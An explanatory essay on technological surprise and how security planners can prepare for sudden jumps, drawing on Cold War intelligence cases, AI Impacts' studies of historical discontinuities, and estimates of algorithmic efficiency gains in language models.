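# Technological Surprise from Algorithmic Breakthroughs, and How AI Security Can Plan for Sudden Jumps

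## What technological surprise is, and for whom

A technological surprise is a technical development that breaks the planning assumptions of the people who must respond to it. On April 7, 2026, Naveen Krishnan, a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center, finished a six-month analysis of cyberattacks that use AI. A few hours later, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human supervision. Krishnan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* that by that evening, a threat model that had looked alarmist in the morning understated the threat.

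Most of the older writing on surprise comes from military intelligence, where the typical case is an attack or a new weapon. In software, the whole development can be a better method, which needs no factory, test range or stockpile that a satellite could photograph.

### Models, compute, algorithms and software flaws

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values. For a language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, the training program has the model predict the next word of a text, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. Developers then usually train it further on tasks that a computer can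 grade, such as writing code that must pass a test.

Compute is the amount of calculation all this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and for language models they often use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × words (or word fragments) of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would keep several thousand specialised chips busy for several weeks. Somebody has to buy, house and power those chips, so outsiders can make a fair guess at who has how many.

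An algorithm is the step-by-step method that the hardware carries out. A computer looking for one name in an alphabetical list of a million can take a million steps if it reads from the top. If it opens the list in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name, and repeats, it needs about 20 steps on the same machine with the same list. In AI, the algorithm includes the structure of the model, the rule for adjusting its parameters, and the way it uses computation when it answers a question. An algorithmic breakthrough is a new method that gets much more capability from the same hardware and data, or that makes a previously infeasible task feasible, and counting chips will not reveal it.

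In security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software. For example, a program may accept more data than it has reserved memory for, so the surplus overwrites something important. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, such as to take control of the machine. A patch is the corrected code. Security people call a flaw a zero-day while the software's maker doesn't know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

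When a capability arrives a year early, the loss of preparation time mainly hurts defenders. An attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works, but an operator is protected only after the maker has written and tested a patch and the operator has installed it. Some systems are very hard to patch. Krishnan's examples are an implanted pacemaker and a nuclear plant, which cannot halt its reactor for every update.

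### When a surprise counts as strategic

*Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, sets stricter criteria for what it calls strategic technological surprise. The development must unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions. It must alter a strategic domain, which means upsetting the existing balance or normal practice in at least one field that matters to a country's security or prosperity. It must also require a major response, such as new institutions or a large shift of money. Finally, it must surprise someone responsible for policy, not just members of the public.

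Langan Riekhof and Lin concede that requiring a major response makes the label "strategic surprise" partly discretionary, because it then depends on how policymakers react. A government could lower its count of strategic surprises by not responding to them. Whether an event broke an assumption is easier to check, because planners have often written the assumption down.

They also sort surprises by the stage of a technology's life at which they arise. Surprise at the emergence of something new is rare. One of their cases is the discovery in 1982 of prions, infectious agents that need no DNA or RNA, which eventually forced changes in food and blood safety. Planners may also expect a technology but misjudge when it will arrive. An existing technology can be put to a new use, as in Ukraine, where soldiers use hobby quadcopters, designed for aerial photography, to direct artillery and drop grenades.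 A technology can also spread faster than rules and habits adapt. Electric light took almost 70 years to reach most American households, and large language models have spread much faster. Later effects may take decades to appear, as with asbestos, or may depend on other inventions, as the internet's did on cheap personal computers and phones.

Langan Riekhof and Lin think open publication has made it less likely that a new technology's emergence will come as a surprise, and they worry more about unplanned uses and slow systemic effects. That seems right for drones, but it is less reassuring for algorithms, because a company can keep a new training method secret until the product is ready.

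### Sputnik and the Soviet bomb

The National Academies' report for the US Army, *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), describes surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. The same event can therefore surprise one observer and not another, as two Soviet achievements of the early Cold War show.

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, it stunned the American public and press but not the White House. *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, a 2017 article by Ryan and Keeley in the CIA's journal, traces the earlier warnings through the files. In December 1955, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and by March 1957 they thought it possible that same year. Advisers had also told President Eisenhower that the first country to orbit a satellite would gain prestige. He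 nevertheless backed the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which would be ready a year later than an Army alternative, because it promised better science and kept the satellite separate from secret missile work. He misjudged the reaction to Sputnik. Most of Congress knew no more than the public did, because the CIA had briefed only a few senior members. An Ohio congressman who was almost certainly not among them accused the agency of being asleep.

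This account appeared in the CIA's own journal, a sympathetic outlet, and not everyone accepts it. The intelligence historian Vince Houghton was somewhat skeptical in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017), remarking that agencies sometimes produce papers like these to protect themselves. The National Security Archive (2020), a research institute that publishes declassified records, counts Sputnik among the many Soviet advances that American intelligence missed.

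The disagreement is partly about what a warning has to contain. Intelligence officers distinguish strategic warning, the knowledge that something is coming, from tactical warning, which includes the date. Analysts were right about the capability and the year but did not know the day. In a 1958 review, the CIA admitted that they had estimated what the Soviets could do without predicting that they would do it. The National Security Archive has the stronger case on the intercontinental missile, because when Moscow announced a successful test in August 1957, the CIA could neither confirm nor deny it.

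The first Soviet atomic test, on August 29, 1949, surprised even the specialists. In October 1946, American analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, and they circulated the same projection five days before the test. Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records on the test, points to a paper that repeated the 1953 date on September 20, three weeks after the bomb had gone off.

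Soviet secrecy had left the analysts with little information, so they worked from the uranium supply, which they believed they could measure. The United States and Britain controlled most of the known high-grade ore, and prewar geological surveys showed little of it on Soviet territory, so the analysts assumed that ore limited the whole programme. Then a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported shipments of 30 tons a month of distilled calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from ore. The United States made three to five tons of it a year. According to Steury, that much calcium implied as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that the known ore could not support such a programme, and they trusted the ore figure over the calcium report. But Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals.

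Estimating a rival's AI progress from its stock of chips is the same kind of inference. American officials made a version of this inference about China before DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025. Langan Riekhof and Lin report that the release shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers.

People disagreed even about the size of the 1949 error. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that his agency had been wrong by only a few months and that he did not think the Soviet test had surprised it. A senator on the committee called the forecast very bad. Both could cite the same estimate, because the test came about ten months before its "earliest possible" date and almost four years before its "most probable" one. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the gap at five years or more, but the 1948 memorandum they cite does not support that figure. For a planner, it matters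 which of the estimate's two dates the defence budget assumed.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

The calcium reports fit a pattern that scholars had found in surprise attacks. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, wrote that clues to the Japanese attack were scattered across several government agencies in 1941. Some were lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese move southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed others, and security rules kept others from being shared. Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the book's foreword, called the result a "supremely ordinary blunder" in a passage reprinted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). He thought the real danger was a "poverty of expectations", a fixation on familiar threats at the expense of likely ones.

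In *Surprise Attack*, the political scientist Richard Betts compares Pearl Harbor with the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. He argues that such attacks succeed because political leaders do not believe the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them.

The two Soviet cases support this only in part. Bitterfeld looks like Schelling's poverty of expectations, because the right office had the evidence but dismissed it on the basis of a belief about ore. Eisenhower, however, accepted his warnings but thought the event would matter little, and no improvement in intelligence collection would have changed that. Langan Riekhof and Lin add more ordinary reasons why a warned official may still be unprepared, such as receiving the warning too early or having something more urgent to deal with.

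Historians start from the disasters, so their accounts call for some caution. They already know which signal was true, and they seldom count the warnings that officials ignored without harm. Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* rejects the usual verdict of success or failure and places warnings on a spectrum between the two, where Sputnik would fall somewhere in the middle.

These lessons also apply only partly to algorithmic breakthroughs. The attack on Pearl Harbor needed a fleet and the atomic bomb needed uranium, but a new algorithm may need only a few researchers and some computing time. There may be no signal to detect until they find it.

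### Trend, expectation, threshold, disclosure

People call an advance sudden for at least four different reasons, and the reasons need not occur together.

A discontinuity is a sudden break in a trend. Suppose the top speed of some vehicle has risen by one kilometre per hour each year for decades, and then rises by 20 in a single year. That is a discontinuity of about 20 years, because the jump equals 20 years of progress at the earlier rate. One can identify a discontinuity from a record of measurements, without knowing what anyone predicted.

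A surprise shows that someone's forecast was wrong, which can happen without a sudden jump in the technology. The American forecast of the Soviet nuclear programme proved wrong in 1949, but nothing in the record suggests that the programme had leapt ahead. A sudden jump can also be expected by the people working on it. The first atomic bombs broke the earlier trend in explosive power, which the physicists who built them had been trying to do.

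Gradual progress can also make something new possible when it crosses a threshold. A rocket that reaches 90 percent of orbital speed puts nothing into orbit, so Soviet rocketry did not need a sudden advance in October 1957 to go from no satellites in orbit to one.

Disclosure, finally, is when outsiders learn of progress that somebody has already made. The National Academies treat the revelation of secret advances as its own type of surprise. Their example is the British work on Enigma, the German cipher machine. Britain was reading Enigma messages during the Second World War but did not declassify its codebreaking machine, the Bombe, until the mid-1970s. The United States disclosed the 1949 Soviet atomic test 25 days after it took place. Filters aboard a US weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the test on September 3, and President Truman told the public on September 23. Burr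 thinks the announcement probably stunned Stalin, who did not know that the United States could detect a test.

The remedy depends on the kind of surprise. If developers disclose their work too late, a government can ask to see it before release, but that doesn't help with a method nobody has found yet. If a threshold lies ahead on a steady trend, officials who know where it is can measure the distance to it and start preparing.

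Krishnan's surprise in April 2026 involved at least a broken expectation and a disclosure. Some officials knew before he did, because Anthropic had briefed the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of Commerce before the launch. Determining whether the model also broke a trend requires a series of measurements from before and after the release.

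## Discontinuities in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, spent about five years looking for discontinuities, or sudden departures from past trends, in data on ships, bridges, explosives, telegraph cables and many other older technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 38 trends (37 by another count in the same post). Ten events clearly broke an established pattern and put at least one trend more than 100 years ahead of where past progress would have predicted. Five more did so by 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events were also ahead by ten years or more, but the earlier data were so short, sparse or noisy that Grace did not find the departures clearly remarkable.

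### Expressing a jump in years

The researchers started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Some came from friends and readers, some from people hoping for a bounty, and some from image searches for graphs with abrupt bends. For the cases they pursued, they chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and assembled the successive records. At each record, they compared the progress with what an observer would have expected by then. The calculation in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* comes down to this:

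size in years = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and is now 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Many technologies improve by a percentage each year instead of a fixed amount. For these the researchers used logarithms, so that every doubling counts as the same amount of progress:

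size in years = ln(new record ÷ last record) ÷ g − years since the last record

where g, the earlier growth rate, is ln(last record ÷ first record) ÷ years between them.

Much of this rested on judgment. The researchers decided where the relevant stretch of history began and whether it looked linear or exponential, and they considered other shapes only when the data very clearly required one. If progress sped up, they waited for the third point before treating the faster pace as the new trend. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged that the new record fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old ones.

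Because the formula subtracts the years that have passed, a century of standstill followed by a century's worth of progress in one day counts as a discontinuity of size zero. That is reasonable for describing a trend, but anyone who had planned around the standstill would still be surprised.

### The atomic bomb as a worked example

Engineers rate an explosive by its relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the highest rating rose from around 0.5, for early gunpowder, to around 2. In 1945, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki reached about 4,500.

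Effectiveness had grown fourfold in 1,000 years. If that growth was exponential, its rate g was ln(4) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.0014 a year. The bomb multiplied the record by 2,250, which is equivalent to ln(2,250) ÷ g, or roughly 5,600 years of progress. If the growth was linear, effectiveness had risen by 0.0015 a year, and the bomb's gain of 4,498 would have taken about three million years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. It also assumes exponential growth, but it uses a slightly lower figure for the best explosive of 1942 and a slightly longer history, which makes past progress look slower and the same bomb a bigger jump. Leaving out early gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years. The bomb was clearly a discontinuity, but the number of years is very sensitive to small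 changes in the old data.

The sizes of the ten large, robust cases come from the data behind AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

| Event | Date | What the researchers measured | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
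| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | longest bridge span | about 130 |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
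| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

### Where the jumps came from

The atomic bomb used a different source of energy from earlier explosives. Chemical explosives rearrange the bonds between atoms, while fission splits the nucleus, which holds vastly more energy for its weight. This difference explains the size of the jump, and the earlier trend in explosives gave no sign of it. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. Physicists had better evidence than the trend. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most of them came to consider such weapons plausible from about 1939, roughly six years before the first ones existed. The Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The money surely made the bomb arrive sooner, but the prospect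 of so large a jump was also the reason to spend it.

The superconductor case also began with a discovery in basic science. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, and over the next 75 years the record rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year. Physicists thought the leading theory, from 1957, ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, two researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, and a related material passed 90 kelvin the following year. The 1986 ceramic was about 26 years ahead of the temperature trend, but that trend had been uneven, and Grace considers the material more surprising than the temperature. Someone tracking only temperatures in 1986 could have seen the ceramic as part of the same uneven trend, but a physicist had good reason to expect further gains.

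The 1919 Atlantic flight was easier to foresee. Ocean liners had been getting faster for about eighty years, and the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, with a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, would have been only about six years ahead of that trend. It couldn't fly anything like the 1,600 miles required, so aeroplanes were missing from the record of Atlantic crossing speeds while their speed and range both improved. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in about 16 hours, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump that reflected sixteen years of fairly steady improvement in aircraft.

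The physics of ballistic missiles made a jump in speed almost unavoidable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at speed v and at the best angle travels a distance of v² ÷ g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Covering 1,600 miles takes a launch speed of about 5 kilometres per second, which gives a speed over the ground of about 7,000 knots. The fastest military crossing of the Atlantic until then had averaged 288 knots, so any ballistic missile that could make the crossing had to beat the record more than twentyfold. Grace argues that someone could have forecast this by watching rocket speeds climb faster than aircraft speeds and noting when they would be high enough for intercontinental range. In August 1957 the CIA had difficulty confirming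 the test, but the effect of such a missile on delivery times was never in doubt.

The telegraph followed a similar path, since telegraphs already worked on land and the attempts to lay an Atlantic cable were public. The advance was also narrower than the 2,085-year figure suggests. The first cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed within weeks.

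Other jumps seem to have happened because somebody wanted an extreme object. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry passengers to the Far East. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but failed commercially, and its American venture brought in $120,000 when the company had expected $700,000. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but not worth having. Technology sets the limits in such cases, but it is hard to predict from the trend in past records when a rich or determined customer will build something at those limits.

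Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, the temperature record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times as fast as before. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, planners who have just seen a jump should prepare for more fast progress.

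### How much depends on the choice of curve, measure and case

The *Great Eastern* counts as a discontinuity of about 400 years only if ship size was growing exponentially. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares it with the largest ships of the Royal Navy, because no long record of all ships exists. These naval ships seem to have grown faster than exponentially. If one plots 1 ÷ tonnage³ against time, the points fall roughly along a straight line, which corresponds to

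tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

with c and d chosen to fit the data. This curve is a hyperbola, and it heads for infinity in about 1869, when the straight line reaches zero. Measured against it, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early by cargo capacity and 13 by weight.

The smaller figures don't show that the ship was ordinary, because the curve used to calculate them limits how large they can be. It implies infinitely large ships in 1869, so it can't put a ship launched in 1858 more than 11 years ahead of the trend, whatever its size. In reality, it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger one. The forecaster Nuño Sempere measured the lead this way in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He used length and got 41 years, since the first longer ship came in 1899. His method avoids extrapolation, but it can't measure a lead until a later ship has ended it.

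Sempere found even wider gaps in the record for travelling around the world. The arrival of scheduled liners and trains around 1870 put the record 740 years ahead of trend when measured in days saved, and 1,986 years ahead when measured in halvings of the journey time. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead by the first method and 27.5 years ahead by the second. The first method also implies that journey times will eventually become negative, which is a good reason to distrust it here.

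Choosing a different measure can remove a discontinuity. AI Impacts compared the cost of explosive power and found no clear improvement from nuclear weapons. In 2014 dollars, the explosive force of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 from TNT, $5,600 from ammonium nitrate, $16,800 from one additional early atomic bomb, and $111,000 from the average bomb with development included. (The figures for the chemical explosives leave out the casing and assembly, so they are probably too low.) *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress on this measure may be smooth because people work hardest on the measures they care about most, and find many small improvements there. If so, smooth measures would also be the best ones to forecast with.

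A measure that shows smooth progress can be useful to someone buying explosives, but it is little help to a city that might be bombed. In 1945, it mattered that a single aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, and that depended on the bomb's explosive power per kilogram. It is also much easier to find a smooth measure after the event than to know beforehand which one to trust. Security planners have to start from the capability that would do the damage and accept that its progress may come in jumps.

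Any estimate of how often discontinuities occur depends most on which cases are chosen. AI Impacts searched for discontinuities and says that its results give only a loose upper bound for technology in general. Twelve of the 38 trends it studied, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. Four of the ten events that produced these discontinuities involved crossing the Atlantic. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities of all kinds, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Six trends more closely measured what a product is for, such as cotton cleaned per worker, and none contained a large discontinuity.

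Some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin did not produce one in American syphilis deaths, perhaps because the previous treatment also worked and differed mainly in being much more unpleasant. After the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, but the century-by-century record was too uneven to show a robust discontinuity.

### Old skills and the jet engine

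The size of a jump in years does not tell us who will be able to cope with it. Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied how technological change affects firms in a 1986 paper, summarised in AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*. They called an innovation competence-enhancing if it refines firms' existing skills, and competence-destroying if it makes those skills obsolete, as Bergek and colleagues (2013) explain in *Technological discontinuities and the challenge for incumbent firms*. In a follow-up, *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*, Anderson and Tushman proposed that newcomers launch the standard designs that emerge after a competence-destroying innovation, while established firms launch those that follow a competence-enhancing one. They tested this with records from cement and minicomputer manufacturing.

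The distinction is useful for security because an organisation has to respond with the people it employs. Even a big jump can leave old skills valuable. The Nagasaki bomb needed precisely shaped conventional explosives to compress its plutonium, so the project still depended on explosives experts. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a comparison of two discontinuities in cancer drug research, adds that who falls behind depends both on the loss of old skills and on whether a firm can gain access to new ones.

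Edward Constant, a historian of technology, drew a more encouraging lesson about foresight in *The origins of the turbojet revolution* (1980). He described the "presumptive anomaly", which occurs when engineers can infer from science that a design that still works well will fail under future conditions, or that a very different design would do much better. A lecture in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Wings & Things Guest Lecture Series* applies this idea to the aircraft of the mid-1930s, whose piston engines could turn a propeller only so fast. Propeller tips move through the air faster than the aircraft does, and the propeller loses efficiency as they approach the speed of sound. Engineers could calculate that limit while propeller aircraft were still setting records.

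The arrival of the jet engine in the 1940s did not push the airspeed record even ten years ahead of its previous trend. AI Impacts found only one jump of more than ten years in the record between 1903 and 1976, a 19-year jump by a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, in 1956. Established makers of piston engines, including Rolls-Royce, did much of the work of turning jet designs into usable engines. So engineers could replace the principle a machine worked on, for reasons they had worked out in advance, without breaking the trend in its performance.

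A presumptive anomaly, in which scientific theory indicates that a radically different technology would work better, can warn of jumps that trend-watching misses. It would have warned of the atomic bomb after 1939. But it depends on the theory being right, and in superconductivity the accepted theory was a reason not to expect the jump.

### A base rate and its limits for AI

Grace estimates an average of one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years of a trend, or 0.1 percent a year. These events accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in the average trend. At that rate, a single trend has about a 1 percent chance of such a jump in a decade, and a government that depended on 50 independent trends would have a 39 percent chance of at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because real trends are not independent, as the Atlantic cases show, and because AI Impacts picked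 trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities. But someone who watches many technologies should still expect an occasional large jump, even if each technology rarely has one.

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in a separate count. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read up on each, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He considered the discontinuity big in 12 of the 50 technologies (24 percent). Guessing that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he arrived at 4 in 50, or roughly a 10 percent chance that a technology ever has a large, robust discontinuity. Excluding printing, the big discontinuities came an average of 88 years after 1750 or the technology's beginnings, whichever was later. From that he estimated a yearly chance of about 1 percent for technologies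 that have such a discontinuity at some point, and so about 0.1 percent for technologies overall.

This matches Grace's rate, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because Sempere used her results to help choose the one-third discount. He also relied on his own reading of encyclopedia articles, and warned that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many. The list may also favour inventions that became famous because they changed something quickly.

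For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to about 30 percent, with perhaps a 2 percent chance each year if AI jumps at all. He said he had not made this adjustment in a principled way. AI Impacts covered only two AI trends. Chess programs showed no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, a 2012 program that labelled images far more accurately than its rivals, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which was only two years old. Researchers still dispute whether AI progress jumps, and two cases are too few to settle the question.

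This measure also works poorly for a fast-moving field. Suppose some AI ability doubles every six months. AI Impacts counts only discontinuities of at least ten years of progress, so a jump would have to multiply the ability by about a million to qualify. A hundredfold jump overnight would equal only 3.3 years of progress and would not count. Yet it would already be too late for a defender with a lead time of two years, meaning the time needed to put a safeguard in place after deciding to do so.

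## How large algorithmic breakthroughs have been

AI researchers usually size a new method by the computing it saves, not by years of progress. The compute-equivalent gain is the number of times more compute the old method would need to match the new one:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs, for the same performance

Suppose the old method needs 6 × 10²² FLOP to reach a certain test score, and the new one needs 2 × 10²² FLOP. The gain is then 3. A developer who uses 6 × 10²² FLOP on the new method has an effective compute of 18 × 10²² FLOP, provided that the gain is still 3 at this larger budget. If the old method can't reach the score with any amount of compute, the gain has no finite value.

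### Algorithms outside AI

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and grouped the algorithms into 113 families. Each family contains exact algorithms for one problem, such as sorting a list. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly as the problem gets bigger. The average family had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm, and nearly half of the families barely improved.

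At the other extreme, 14 percent of families improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. In most of these, the number of steps the first algorithm took grew exponentially with the size of the input. One example is arranging items in the best possible search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly. In 1971, Donald Knuth reduced the work to roughly the cube of the number of items, and Hu and Tucker reduced it further the same year. For 1,000 items, ignoring constant factors, these two improvements cut the work from an infeasible number of operations to about a billion, and then to about 10,000.

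The same algorithmic improvement can bring a small or enormous gain, depending on the size of the problem. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the gain rises from 15-fold with 100 items to about 4 million-fold with 100 million. It grows because the fast method needs only one more step when the list doubles. With inputs of a thousand items, 18 percent of the algorithm families improved faster than computer hardware did. That share was 30 percent with a million items and 43 percent with a billion.

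Sherry and Thompson describe improvements in algorithms as "large, but infrequent", whereas chips got faster fairly smoothly. Grace (2013), however, found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that progress in areas such as chess, factoring and machine learning was mostly incremental and fairly smooth over the years. In those areas, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

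Much of this disagreement comes from what each study measured. Sherry and Thompson left out improvements too small to change how fast an algorithm's number of steps grows with problem size, so their graphs can show only large jumps. Grace looked mainly at the performance of finished programs, in which many small changes accumulate. Averages can also hide jumps. Programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once improved by 5 to 15 percent a year in competitions, but the improvement varied widely between problems.

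### The transformer

The standard example of a breakthrough in AI is the transformer, a model design from 2017. Many earlier language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory of what came before. In a transformer, each word can draw directly on all the earlier words in the model's input. A transformer can also process every position in a text at once during training, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

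Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated progress from published results. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for predicting the next word in standard collections of text, and fitted a formula of this form:

prediction error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Ho and colleagues fitted a model that multiplies real quantities, such as model size, by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year, so a model of a given size counts for more in 2020 than in 2014. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), and slightly different methods gave eight to nine months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a reduction in compute of about 22,000-fold, though Ho and colleagues caution that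 they never observed a reduction that large in their data.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the transformer reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of average algorithmic progress. But larger models and better methods tended to arrive together, so published results are a poor guide to how much any single invention contributed.

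In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) first trained versions of a small modern transformer, replacing one component at a time with an older one to measure how much more compute each replacement required. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a gain of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous estimates from other research for changes the team hadn't tested, the total stayed below 100, far short of 22,000.

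They then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes. Some error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly, so they measured the error above that floor. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to bring this error down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run.

Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, and estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. An early transformer accounts for a factor of 352. "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, accounts for another factor of 3.7. The rule it replaced gave too little compute to the text. Everything else they counted contributes a factor of 2.6. Because the gains multiply, they compare them by their logarithms.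 The transformer's share is ln(352) ÷ ln(3,360), or 72 percent, and adding Chinchilla scaling brings the share to 88 percent.

Ho and colleagues may have found only 7.2 in the earlier study because they assumed that a transformer lowers the error by a fixed percentage at every model size, and used the calendar year to account for other progress. If the transformer's advantage grew with model size, they would probably have attributed much of that growth to the passage of time.

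### How a gain can grow with scale

For both designs, the error above the floor falls roughly as a power of compute:

error = A × C^(−a)

This is a straight line on a graph where each step along either axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount, and the exponent a determines its slope. If a new method lowers A but does not change a, the old and new lines are parallel, and the method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If it raises a, the new line is steeper and the gap widens as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues measured slopes of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, which implies that the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold rise in compute.

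Take an invented method that gives a gain of 2 at 10¹⁷ FLOP and doubles its advantage with each tenfold rise:

gain = 2 × 2^(log₁₀ C − 17)

where C is the compute of the old method. There are seven tenfold steps between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴, so the gain at 10²⁴ is 2 × 2⁷ = 256.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Gain | Compute with the new method (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10¹⁹ | 8 | 1.25 × 10¹⁸ |
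| 10²¹ | 32 | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10²⁴ | 256 | 3.9 × 10²¹ |

A university group testing at 10¹⁷ FLOP would correctly report that the method halves the compute needed for training, while a company working at 10²⁴ FLOP would correctly find a 256-fold reduction.

The compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the gain in this example would rise by about 53 percent a year even if nobody invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues show the same effect with real designs, in a series of ever larger transformers that use only part of the network for each word. The series seems to gain about 63 percent in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2, so by that measure there is no yearly progress.

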